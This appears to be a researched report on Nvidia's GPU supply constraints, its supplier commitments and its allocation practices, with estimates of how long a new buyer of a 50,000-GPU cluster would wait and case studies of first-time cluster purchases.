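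C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, sounded less relaxed in July, when he called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", as quoted in Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel and had an interest in stressing how much customers wanted CoWoS. But Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, also found packaging short in the third quarter, along with TSMC's two newest logic processes. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from Tom's Hardware, likewise suggests that TSMC has no trouble filling its packaging lines. These reports are compatible with a shortfall shrinking from 20% to 10%, since even a smaller shortage can leave a new customer with nothing to buy.

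Extra logic wafers for AI come mainly from other industries. SemiAnalysis calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its smartphone N3 wafers to AI in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, given enough memory and packaging. Phone sales were weakening, so some of this may have happened. This source shrinks quickly, though. Once AI takes 86% of N3 output, there is little left to move from phones and PCs, and an accelerator designer that wants more wafers has to take them from another. Chen reports that Amazon's chip division recently gained N3 capacity, so established customers can still increase their shares.

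Memory looks like the harder problem. SemiAnalysis estimated that a 25% cut in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free up ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. HBM uses three times the wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would produce only about a quarter of the HBM needed that year. SemiAnalysis expected a smaller cut of 10–15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for it.

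By August, memory had become Nvidia's most visible supply problem. Martin interprets Nvidia's August call as citing memory as the biggest constraint, but Nvidia did not rank its constraints. When an analyst asked for a ranking, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said only that the "entire supply chain is challenged". Nvidia did single out the price of memory. Kress said it had risen more than expected and would go higher in 2027, and forecast that gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the January quarter.

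A high price doesn't physically limit output, because a buyer as profitable as Nvidia can pay it. But in the same quarter Nvidia also committed to far larger purchases, mainly of memory, probably because it expected memory to be scarce later. Substrates may be almost as tight a constraint. Morgan Stanley named them and HBM as the key constraints in April, and Kinsus's full expansion is nearly two years away.

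Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. SemiAnalysis's two-year estimate for logic wafers implies a similar date.

### Does supply meet only 70% of demand?

After the August results, Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reported that Nvidia could supply only about 70% of what its customers wanted. This seems to confuse a growth rate with a share. If this year's revenue is 1, the 70% growth that Kress forecast gives a supply of 1.7 next year, and the doubling in customers' forecasts gives a demand of 2:

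share of demand met = 1.7 ÷ 2 = 85%.

The confusion probably began when Huang told analysts that "we have supply for 70%". In context, he meant 70% growth, not 70% of demand. If supply grew 70%, it would meet only 70% of demand if customers wanted 2.43 times this year's amount, an increase of 143%.

Huang said that growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher" but gave no number. Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling", which could mean that the growth rate would double, from about 100% to 200%. Nvidia would then meet only 57% of demand. But three analysts on the call described demand as growing by 100%, and Huang didn't correct them, so the best reading is that Nvidia would meet 85% of demand.

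Even 85% is a rough figure. It is based on revenue, and Nvidia will raise prices at the start of the next fiscal year. If the increases averaged 10%, 70% more revenue would mean only about 55% more equipment for customers. But duplicate orders and Nvidia's higher November forecast could put the true share above 85%.

For a new cluster owner, how Nvidia divides the 15% shortfall among customers matters more than the average. If Nvidia cut every order equally, a developer that asked for 50,000 GPUs would get 42,500 and could still leave the cloud. But if Nvidia fully supplied customers who account for 70% of demand, the others would have 15 points of supply to meet 30 points of demand, and would get half of what they asked for. If the fully supplied customers accounted for 80% of demand, the others would get a quarter.

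### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia secures supply mainly through supply commitments, which are binding promises to buy components or manufacturing capacity. Nvidia pays as the parts arrive, and the supplier has a guaranteed buyer for what it builds. With a prepayment, Nvidia pays in advance, and the supplier can spend the cash on the factory. This helps most when a small supplier couldn't otherwise afford to expand, but Nvidia could lose more if the supplier fails to deliver.

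Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports $279 billion in supply commitments as of late July, up from $119 billion three months earlier. Of this, $92 billion is due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year, $88 billion the year after that, and about $12 billion in later years. The commentary does not list prepayments separately.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* attributes the whole $160 billion increase in commitments to memory. Nvidia said the increase was "primarily" for memory, so the amount for memory is somewhat lower. Some of the $160 billion also pays for higher prices rather than more parts.

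A purchase commitment from Nvidia doesn't increase the supply of memory in the short run. The factories are already full, so it mostly determines who gets their output, and leaves less for other buyers. Over two or three years it can increase supply, because firm orders give a memory maker reason to build more cleanroom. Both effects help a developer that buys from Nvidia. For a developer that hoped to design its own accelerator, a competitor would already have booked much of the supply chain.

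The commitments still fall short of what Nvidia will need. If Nvidia has revenue of about $700 billion next fiscal year, at the 72–73% gross margin that Kress forecast, its costs will be roughly $190 billion. In July, it had committed to less than half that amount for the year. It will have some parts left over from this year's purchases, and it has signed more agreements since July. Even so, the supply that Huang said Nvidia had for 70% growth must have included a good deal that suppliers had indicated they could provide but Nvidia had not yet contracted to buy.

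Reports of Nvidia's commitments differ widely, mainly because some include what it has promised to customers, landlords and companies it invests in. The August figures break down as follows:

| Nvidia's commitments, August 2026 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Supply and manufacturing capacity | 279 |
| Cloud services, its own data centre leases, equity investments and capital spending | 87 |
| Agreements with AI clouds, and leases it expects to pass to others | 56 |
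| Guarantees for customers' sites | 108.5 |
| Total | 530.5 |

Only the $279 billion buys parts and production capacity for accelerators. Nvidia adds the first two rows to get $366 billion and lists the rest separately.

Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, describes November's $390 billion as supply commitments, so it presumably updates August's figure of $279 billion. If so, commitments rose by $111 billion in one quarter.

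The combined totals for suppliers and customers are harder to reconcile. The $540 billion that Shilov gives for November probably leaves out the $105 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus, which takes effect only in phases. Without that guarantee, August's $530.5 billion total falls to $425.5 billion, and adding the $111 billion rise in supply commitments gives $536.5 billion, close to the November figure. Otherwise, everything except supply commitments must have fallen by about $100 billion, and Nvidia was not obviously cutting back. If the November total does leave out the guarantee, Nvidia's other commitments grew by about a quarter in three months instead of hardly at all.

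### What 50,000 GPUs take from the supply chain

The example order is tiny compared with these bookings. By a common rule of thumb of 15 GPUs per packaging wafer, it would need about 3,300 wafers. That count is nearly right for the B300 but far too low for Rubin. The table uses Morgan Stanley's estimates of GPUs per wafer and of Nvidia's 2026 booking.

| | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per packaging wafer | 14 | 8 |
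| Packaging wafers for 50,000 GPUs | 3,570 | 6,250 |
| Share of Nvidia's whole booking (875,000 wafers) | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Share of the wafers booked for that GPU | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Output time at 130,000 wafers a month | 20 hours | 35 hours |

The Vera CPUs in the Rubin racks also need CoWoS packaging and would add about 1,100 wafers. The B300 share is still about 0.4% with DigiTimes' slightly smaller figure for Nvidia's booking.

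The order would use similarly small shares of the other inputs. At 288 gigabytes per GPU, either version would use 14.4 million gigabytes of HBM, or 0.36% of what Morgan Stanley expected all accelerators to use in 2026. The Rubin version would need about 4,000 N3 logic wafers by Morgan Stanley's figures. SemiAnalysis's smartphone calculation implies nearly twice as many, perhaps because it includes the CPUs and networking chips that go with each GPU. Even at the higher number, the order would take less than 1% of the year's N3 wafers.

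Rubin's 2.4% probably understates the share of available supply that the order would have taken in late 2026. Many of the wafers that TSMC packages in 2026 will reach customers as racks only in 2027, and Morgan Stanley made its estimate in May, before TrendForce cut its forecast for Rubin. The same order would have equalled about 28% of Vera Rubin revenue in its first quarter. A newcomer asking for the first racks of a new generation therefore competes for much less supply than the annual booking suggests.

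The wait for a Blackwell order depends mainly on how Nvidia allocates its output, since TSMC could package all 50,000 GPUs in less than a day. If Nvidia increased its total output by 5% and gave all of the increase to customers with existing allocations, a new cluster owner would wait as long as before. If Nvidia moved the new owner's order to the front without increasing output, it would have to divert only about 0.4% of its packaged wafers from other customers.

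## How Nvidia decides which customers are served first

Allocation is how a seller divides scarce supply among its customers. It differs from filling orders as they arrive, rationing by price, or refusing to sell.

Suppose Nvidia can ship 1,000 racks in a quarter and three customers want 500 each. In a first-come queue, the two customers that ordered earliest get all their racks and the third waits. If Nvidia rations by price, it charges more until at least one customer buys less. With allocation, Nvidia sets the shares itself, and might send one customer 500 racks, another 400 and the third 100. If Nvidia refused to supply the third customer, it would send that customer nothing, even in a later quarter when it had racks to spare.

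### Nvidia's stated rules

Nvidia's public account of its rules comes mostly from its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In February 2024 he told analysts that Nvidia allocates its chips fairly (Fortune, 2024). On a podcast in July 2025, he was asked how Nvidia handled competing requests from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. He said "just call me" and dismissed the idea of favouritism (Benzinga, *As Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg And Sam Altman Chase Nvidia AI Chips*).

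Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained the process to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because both chips and data centres take a long time to build. The customer then has to place a purchase order, and without one "all the talking in the world won't make a difference". After that, Nvidia serves customers "first in, first out". Huang gave one exception, which is that Nvidia may serve someone else first to keep its own output moving if a customer's data centre isn't ready or the customer lacks another component it needs.

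Huang also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and sticks to the price it quotes, even if demand then "goes through the roof". If that is right, a developer that offered 10% extra on the 50,000-GPU order would add $350 million to $600 million to its bill without moving up the queue.

These rules leave open whether Nvidia dates a customer's place in the queue from its purchase order or from the forecast that came before it. Huang's 2024 remarks suggest that forecasts matter a lot. The large cloud companies, then 40% of Nvidia's data centre business, knew the timing of new products in advance and also "quantities and of course allocation". They couldn't have known their allocation in advance if it depended only on whose order arrived first, so Nvidia must be setting aside output for them. A newcomer that had signed an order and paid would still start behind them.

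The exception for unready sites makes commercial sense, since a rack in storage earns its owner nothing and loses value. It also gives Nvidia a lot of discretion, because customers can't check whether the sites of those served before them were ready.

In *黄仁勋：所有客户抢着买英伟达芯片，我却不断让他们失望*, a short summary of his remarks by 华尔街见闻, Huang says that customers receive far less than they want, and that Nvidia discloses its supply so that none of them suspects it of holding back. His example was a 2-gigawatt project in Australia, worth about $80 billion, which Nvidia was struggling to supply. Fortune points out that Nvidia has a practical reason to reassure customers, because those who think it favours other buyers may order more than they need or consider AMD.

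### What reporters describe

In late November 2026, The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reported that Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among its many cloud customers. It added that this would matter even more if a glut of AI chips developed in 2027, as some in the industry were starting to expect. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of that article, attributes the account to executives at manufacturers. It adds that Huang watches allocation because he needs to keep cloud companies loyal to Nvidia when they could choose AMD's chips or Google's TPUs.

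This doesn't outright contradict Huang's account, since a chief executive can watch a queue closely without changing it. But a queue sorted by order date wouldn't need much watching, and nobody running it would have to consider loyalty. Most likely, Nvidia fills ordinary orders roughly first in, first out, and Huang takes a personal interest in the big ones, which would surely include an order worth several billion dollars from an AI developer.

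If so, places in the queue could depend on who runs the company. Huang resigned in the autumn of 2026 over a personal scandal, and Nvidia announced that its board brought him back on November 23. A developer that had an understanding with one chief executive might have had to start again with another, while a dated purchase order would be worth about the same under either.

Outsiders also think that Nvidia steers chips towards smaller clouds. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm, argues that Huang is funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world", presumably one where Nvidia depends less on a few giants that design competing chips. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that Nvidia allocates some of its scarce GPUs to CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to make sure they exist. Huang said the premise was "just wrong".

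Nvidia's sales figures don't show whether it favours neoclouds over hyperscalers. Smaller customers' share of its data centre revenue has grown since the autumn of 2025, but this could be either because Nvidia favours neoclouds or because hyperscalers are filling more of their buildings with their own chips and renting extra Nvidia machines from neoclouds.

Price may ration Nvidia's chips more than Huang's answer implies. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's hardware had become too expensive even for major cloud providers, some of which looked elsewhere. Nvidia was also about to receive an "avalanche" of wafers and memory. Huang reportedly responded by offering more financing to smaller clouds and data centre developers, who might become loyal customers and absorb the supply. Tom's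 Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* also reports that Huang had begun to doubt whether Nvidia could sustain its huge supply commitments.

Server makers expect Nvidia's next price rise to be about 17%, according to another headline on Le Fil IA. The 50,000-GPU order would then cost between $4.1 billion and $7 billion. A rise that applies to every buyer isn't an auction, so Huang can truthfully say that Nvidia doesn't sell to the highest bidder, but it still excludes the buyers who can least afford it.

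Tangermann also reports speculation that Nvidia created a false shortage to keep prices high. The evidence is thin. It includes a claim by the AI critic Ed Zitron that roughly half of the chips Nvidia has sold are sitting in warehouses. Even if that were true, those chips would belong to customers, and they would most likely be in storage because the customers' buildings weren't ready. That would give Nvidia good reason to apply its readiness rule more strictly.

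### What the terms of sale allow

NVIDIA states in its technical documents that it sells products under the standard terms it supplies when it acknowledges an order, unless the customer has negotiated an individual agreement. Those standard terms don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they address which customers are served first.

Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) for its online shop let the company cap how much a customer buys, push back the delivery date of an existing order without having to justify it, and "refuse to ship an Offering to you for any reason". Nvidia also accepts no liability for late shipments. These terms don't govern purchases of data centre racks, but they show what Nvidia asks for when the customer has no bargaining power.

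The customer has much less freedom than Nvidia. Orders are "non-cancelable" unless the law or the terms provide otherwise, and Nvidia has discretion over whether to grant a request to cancel. The terms also treat an order as an offer, which Nvidia accepts only when it has received approval for the payment and has shipped the product or made it available. Until then, Nvidia has promised very little, even though the customer's offer is binding.

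Terms like these would be dangerous for a new cluster owner, because if Nvidia kept moving the delivery date, the owner could neither get its racks nor easily free its money to buy from AMD. A company spending $3.5 billion would presumably insist on an individual agreement. The clauses worth negotiating for are fixed delivery dates for each batch, payments from Nvidia if it misses them, and a right to cancel and recover any deposit after a certain delay. It is hard to know how much of this Nvidia would concede to a first-time buyer during a shortage.

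Contracts may also matter less in this industry than outsiders would expect. Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract after almost 30 years of business. They rely on trust and on what Huang called "rough justice", in which whichever side gets the worse deal expects to make it up later. A newcomer has no earlier deals with Nvidia that would give it reason to expect better treatment now.

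### Buying through a server maker

When a developer buys from Dell or Supermicro, Nvidia decides how many GPUs the server maker gets, and the server maker decides which customers get the finished machines. Intermediaries commonly reserve the right to make that second decision. For example, the general terms of the distributor TD SYNNEX (2019), which aren't specific to Nvidia, allow it "to allocate the sale of Products among its Customers" and forbid customers to cancel or reschedule without its consent.

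Suppose Nvidia supplies 80% of the GPUs that a server maker asks for, and the server maker fills every order from its long-standing customers, who account for 60% of its demand. That leaves enough GPUs to meet 20% of demand, while new customers account for the other 40%. A new customer would get half of its order, even though Nvidia cut the server maker's supply by only a fifth and may never have heard of the new customer.

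Server makers encourage customers to commit early. David Schmoock of Dell said that buyers who plan ahead with Dell can avoid delays of up to 120 days (Faye, 2026, *AI supply chain strain means Dell wants buyers planning earlier*). That is about 17 weeks, longer than the shortest wait that Taiwanese manufacturers quoted for a GB300 rack in November. Dell benefits from early orders, so its estimate may be too high, but it fits Huang's account of how much forecasts matter.

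Nvidia can also intervene after the server maker has made its choice. In November, Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to suspend shipments to four Southeast Asian countries (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). That instruction concerned exports, but it suggests that server makers hold back finished machines when Nvidia asks them to. A customer who buys through Dell therefore depends on the decisions of both Dell and Nvidia.

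Nvidia's partner programmes are aimed mainly at companies that sell computing to others. Nvidia's AI product agreement allows it to require a company that offers Nvidia products as a cloud service to join a scheme such as the Nvidia Partner Network's cloud programme. This clause wouldn't apply to a developer that uses its cluster only for its own work, but it might if the developer rented out machines between training runs to recover some of the cost.

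Some of Nvidia's conditions for cloud companies concern the clouds' own customers. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* mentions a report that, under one Nvidia scheme, clouds could lease their GPUs only to customers Nvidia had approved. Nvidia denied pausing the scheme. If the report is accurate, Nvidia has some say over who rents its GPUs as well as who buys them, so a developer that fell out with Nvidia could have trouble doing either.

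### What a first-time buyer has to show

Huang told Patel that a customer can order a single graphics card, one rack or $100 billion of equipment, "no problem", as long as it goes through the planning. Nvidia has not published a minimum size or a required track record. Huang said new cloud companies that want Nvidia's help should have a business plan, expertise, passion for the work and some capabilities of their own. A developer with its own money needs less from Nvidia than these companies do, but it still does worse than an established cloud on each of the criteria Huang described.

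| Criterion | Established cloud company | New cluster owner |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Nvidia can compare past forecasts with actual purchases | No history to compare |
| Purchase order | Places large orders regularly | Has to finance $3.5 billion to $6 billion for a first order |
| Order of arrival | Already has orders and forecasts in the queue | Joins behind them |
| Site readiness | Can often send racks to another site if one is late | Loses its turn if its only site is late |

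A new developer's biggest handicap is probably its forecast. Nvidia has to book parts months before a GPU ships, and if it books them for a developer that then fails to raise the money, it has to find another buyer. A large deposit would cover much of that risk, and a developer in a hurry should probably offer one before being asked.

Site readiness is easier to prove. A signed power contract and a photograph of working cooling pipes help a buyer more than a famous founder does. But to get a site ready, a new developer has to spend heavily on a building before it knows when the racks will arrive, and it loses money every month the building stands empty. An established cloud provider can fill an empty building with machines meant for another site.

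### Whether Nvidia's money buys priority

Nvidia invests in many of its customers, which raises the suspicion that they get their chips sooner. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent more than $70 billion on shares of partners and customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. But the largest item, $40.6 billion, is for marketable securities, which usually include bonds that companies buy to hold spare cash. Nvidia's purchases of private securities, a better measure, rose from $1.5 billion to $17.5 billion in a year.

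Huang says that Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners and tries to invest in all the leading AI model companies: "when I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them". Taken literally, this would mean that Nvidia's investments give none of these companies an advantage over the others, but the policy would not help a developer that Nvidia had not invested in.

Nvidia also supports customers by committing to rent machines from cloud companies and by issuing guarantees, which are promises to pay if the customer doesn't. The guarantees reportedly totaled $118 billion in November, up from $108.5 billion in August. Much of that money is not yet at risk because the $105 billion Ohio guarantee takes effect in phases.

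A guarantee gives Nvidia a reason to deliver on time. If the racks for Ohio came late, OpenAI would have less income from the site to pay for it, and Nvidia would be more likely to have to pay instead. The Ohio guarantee is worth 18 to 30 times as much as the whole 50,000-GPU order, so Nvidia would be unlikely to choose Ohio if it had to delay one of the two customers.

There is little direct evidence that Nvidia gives priority to companies it has invested in. CoreWeave, one of those companies, was among the first five known to be running Vera Rubin racks. But so were Google and Microsoft, which have little need for Nvidia's money and would get early deliveries anyway. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because Nvidia wants to invest in companies that will buy a lot of GPUs. Its investments and deliveries would therefore go to the same companies even if it never gave any of them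 priority.

Financing can also move a customer up the queue without breaking any rule. Martin describes Nvidia as using its money to convert AI labs' demand into sales. A lab that can't afford a purchase order isn't in the queue. If Nvidia's guarantee persuades a bank to lend to the lab, the lab might order in March instead of September, and "first in, first out" would place it six months earlier in the queue. For a new cluster owner without such help, the result would be the same as if Nvidia had favoured the lab.

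Testing for favouritism on top of this would require comparing financed and unfinanced customers that placed similar orders in the same month and had their sites ready at the same time. Nvidia has the data, and a regulator could ask for it.

### Fears of slower deliveries and the competition inquiries

Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival AI chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that customers were afraid of Nvidia finding out they had met with Groq. He suggested that a customer who had paid Nvidia in advance might wait a little longer for delivery because it was also buying from someone else. This was a competitor's account of what customers feared, not evidence that Nvidia had delayed a delivery. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross in December 2025.

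Nvidia denies punishing anyone. It said in 2024 that customers can choose whatever solution is best for them, and Huang's statements about fairness amount to the same denial.

Nvidia's treatment of its largest customers partly supports the denial. Google and Amazon still buy enormous numbers of GPUs, and Nvidia has expanded access to its machines for Anthropic, which also trains models on Google's and Amazon's chips. Nvidia clearly doesn't cut off everyone who uses a rival's chips. But it would lose too much by offending Google or Amazon, so we can't infer much from their experience about how it would treat a smaller buyer that split a first order between Nvidia and AMD.

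Fear that Nvidia will delay their orders can discourage developers from buying from AMD, even if Nvidia never does so. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that buying from AMD would delay its Nvidia racks by 20 weeks. The expected delay is only two weeks, but a developer trying to leave the cloud before its rental contract ends may not want to risk the full 20.

In its annual filing of February 2024, Nvidia disclosed that competition regulators in the European Union, the UK and China had asked about its GPU sales and how it allocated supply. French officials had raided its French offices in September 2023. In September 2024, American news reports said that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia penalised buyers that didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena.

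China's market regulator has gone furthest. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions included supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, but the regulator gave few details and continued its investigation. By the end of 2025, none of these authorities had published a finding that Nvidia delayed an order because the customer had also bought from a rival.

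Political attention in late 2026 is mostly on chips that reached China, rather than on how Nvidia allocates its supply. Members of Congress questioned Huang about them for nearly 12 hours on December 1, and Democratic leaders plan another hearing once the new Congress has met, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*. Tangermann thinks the hearings could also reveal more about Nvidia's business practices. Lawmakers who want to know about allocation could ask for order and delivery dates, which would be far more useful than asking Huang whether the process is fair.

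### A place at the back of the queue

Nvidia could, hypothetically, accept a developer's order and deposit and answer every email, but always serve someone else first. This could be seen as either slow allocation or a refusal to supply, even though Nvidia would never have explicitly turned the developer down.

The arithmetic shows how far politeness can go. Take again the server maker with 3,000 racks on order that ships 100 a week. If it serves every other customer first, including those that order later, the developer's wait depends on how quickly new orders come in:

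wait for the first rack = backlog ÷ (racks shipped per week − new racks ordered ahead per week).

| New racks ordered ahead each week | Wait for the first rack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 weeks |
| 25 | 40 weeks |
| 50 | 60 weeks |
| 75 | 120 weeks |
| 90 | 300 weeks |
| 100 or more | No delivery while this continues |

Nvidia's market is close to the case in the bottom row. In August, its customers' forecasts for the next fiscal year came to about 118 racks for every 100 it expected to supply. A developer behind all of those customers in line would get nothing that year, even if Nvidia never turned it away.

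A developer has a very bad allocation if Nvidia would ship to it only after satisfying everyone else, but Nvidia is refusing to supply it if Nvidia would rather leave a spare rack in a warehouse. During a shortage there are no spare racks, so the two cases look the same from outside and have the same effect on the developer's training plans. The difference becomes visible when supply improves enough for Nvidia to have racks to spare.

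That may already be starting. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in late November that excess supply had suddenly appeared in recent weeks. If server makers have unsold GB300 racks and still won't sell them to a developer with cash and a working building, scarcity no longer explains the delay. The developer would first have to check that the unsold machines are the kind it ordered and that export rules allow their sale. Some of them may have been bound for Southeast Asia when Nvidia stopped shipments there.

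The length of the delay is weaker evidence, though it adds up. Suppose the developer starts out thinking that there is a 5% chance of a hidden refusal, and that 20% of genuine orders take longer than 40 weeks. If week 40 passes without a rack, the chance becomes

5% ÷ (5% + 95% × 20%) = 21%.

If only 2% of genuine orders take longer than 60 weeks, the chance after week 60 is 72%. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to find because Nvidia doesn't publish its delivery times. A long wait is also less suspicious during a general disruption, because a delay that affects every buyer isn't evidence of Nvidia's attitude to one of them. For example, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners in late November to halt all server shipments for export checks, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*.

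Comparisons with other customers would be more convincing evidence of a refusal. If several companies ordered the same racks after the developer did, had their sites ready no earlier and still received their racks first, Nvidia would have broken its own stated rules. It might still have a commercial reason, such as a guarantee it wanted to protect. The evidence of a refusal is stronger if Nvidia's explanation keeps changing, or if a server maker offers the developer a date and withdraws it after speaking to Nvidia. A developer that expects trouble should therefore get its place in the queue, the readiness conditions and the reason for each delay in writing.

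Nvidia's internal records would be the best evidence, but even those can be misleading. Nvidia keeps a "block list" of customers it doesn't want to supply, yet Deutscher reports that it sold more than $800 million worth of chips to Megaspeed, a cloud company, after putting the company on the list. Delivery records are therefore needed to confirm whether Nvidia stopped supplying a listed customer.

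## What first-time owners have waited, from Nvidia and from its rivals

Very few developers have bought a first cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators, and those that have rarely publish their order dates. In the recent cases with usable dates, large deliveries began roughly a year after the deal. The table covers six purchases, and its last column names the chips' owner because some of the best-known buyers only lease the chips they use.

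| Buyer and seller | Order or announcement | First chips | Full delivery | Size | Earlier ties to the seller | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, from Nvidia | Order date unpublished; building began in spring 2024 | July 2024 | September 2024 for the first 100,000 | 100,000 GPUs, then 200,000 by early 2025 | Elon Musk's Tesla and X were customers | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
| Anthropic, from Broadcom and Google | May to November 2025 | In volume by summer 2026 | Planned for the end of 2026 | About 1 gigawatt of TPUs | Rented TPUs from Google, which is also a shareholder | A financing company |
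| OpenAI, from AMD | October 2025 | Running by early November 2026 | Over several years | 6 gigawatts | An option on about 10% of AMD, as part of the deal | Unclear |
| Anthropic, from AMD | July 2026 | Running by early November 2026 | Main deliveries start in the first half of 2027 | Up to 2 gigawatts | AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion | Unclear |
| Mistral, from Nvidia | June 2025 | Planned for spring 2026 | Unpublished | 13,800 GPUs at the first site | Nvidia was a shareholder | Mistral |
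| Humain, from Nvidia | May 2025 | Planned for early 2026 | Planned over five years | 18,000 GPUs at first | None | Humain |

The dates for Mistral and Humain are the companies' plans, so they are weaker evidence than the others.

### Orders that took about a year

Anthropic's TPU purchase is the best documented. Google owns the TPU's design, and Broadcom turns it into a chip that TSMC can manufacture. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said Anthropic had placed two orders for racks of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*, the first was for $10 billion and came in the quarter that ended in early August 2025. The second, for $11 billion, came a quarter later, with delivery due in late 2026.

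Broadcom delivered Ironwood to Anthropic in volume in the three months to August 2, according to Statementdog's transcript of Broadcom's September 2026 call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. That puts the wait for the first order at nine to 15 months, though smaller batches may have arrived earlier. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom planned to finish delivering 1 gigawatt in 2026. These dates fit Anthropic's practice of procuring computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, which Global Data Center Hub (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex*.

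Anthropic doesn't seem to own the chips, though Tan described the orders as sales to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a company set up for the purpose borrows roughly $36 billion, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The five-year leases cost $125.2 billion. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the lease cost (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

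Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the machines inside (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The first such site opened in 2026. Anthropic's cloud providers don't control those machines, but it now rents the chips from one owner and the building from another. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment of its own in the first half of 2026, enough to buy about 7,000 Blackwell GPUs if all of it went on GPUs.

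OpenAI's deal with AMD took slightly longer to produce working machines. The companies announced it in October 2025. AMD began shipping its MI455X accelerator in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had its first racks running by early November, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). These racks, called Helios, hold 72 GPUs each, like Nvidia's. *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the other companies with Helios racks in operation.

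OpenAI's 13-month wait for Helios reflects AMD's product schedule more than the shortage, because AMD was still developing the system and could not have delivered it much sooner even to the first customer in line. Anthropic's purchase from AMD better indicates how long buyers wait once the product exists. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reports that the two companies announced the purchase in July 2026, with the main deliveries to start in the first half of 2027. That is a wait of about five to 11 months. The racks Anthropic was already running in November were presumably a small early batch.

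Mistral, the French developer, is closer in size to an ordinary new cluster owner. It announced in June 2025 that it planned to run its own Nvidia machines, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to pay for 13,800 GB300 GPUs near Paris. It hoped to switch them on by the end of June 2026. The loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU, fairly close to the $69,000 implied by a Blackwell rack at $5 million.

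Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state-backed AI company, in May 2025, and a day later Nvidia announced the sale of Humain's first 18,000 GPUs. A newcomer with government backing can evidently get Nvidia's attention without a purchase history. But Humain then waited half a year, until November 2025, for American export approval, a delay unrelated to chip production or Nvidia's queue.

### xAI and the chips meant for Tesla

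xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest example of a developer leaving the cloud. It trained its Grok 2 model on about 24,000 GPUs that it rented from Oracle. In July 2024 Musk said that xAI would build its next cluster itself because it needed to move faster. Dell and Supermicro assembled the racks for the new site in Memphis, called Colossus. Nvidia later announced that construction had taken 122 days and that xAI had started training 19 days after the first rack arrived.

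The 122 days cover building and installation, and xAI never published when it ordered the GPUs, so the figure doesn't prove, as people often claim, that a determined buyer can skip the wait. Musk's companies were also already in Nvidia's queue. An internal Nvidia email from December 2023 refers to H100 orders for X, Musk's social network, with deliveries due in January and June 2024.

Kolodny's *Elon Musk ordered Nvidia to ship thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla to X and xAI* (2024), for CNBC, revealed that email. An Nvidia employee wrote in it that Musk was giving X priority by redirecting 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla, and that Tesla would get the 12,000 X had on order in exchange. Musk replied publicly that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

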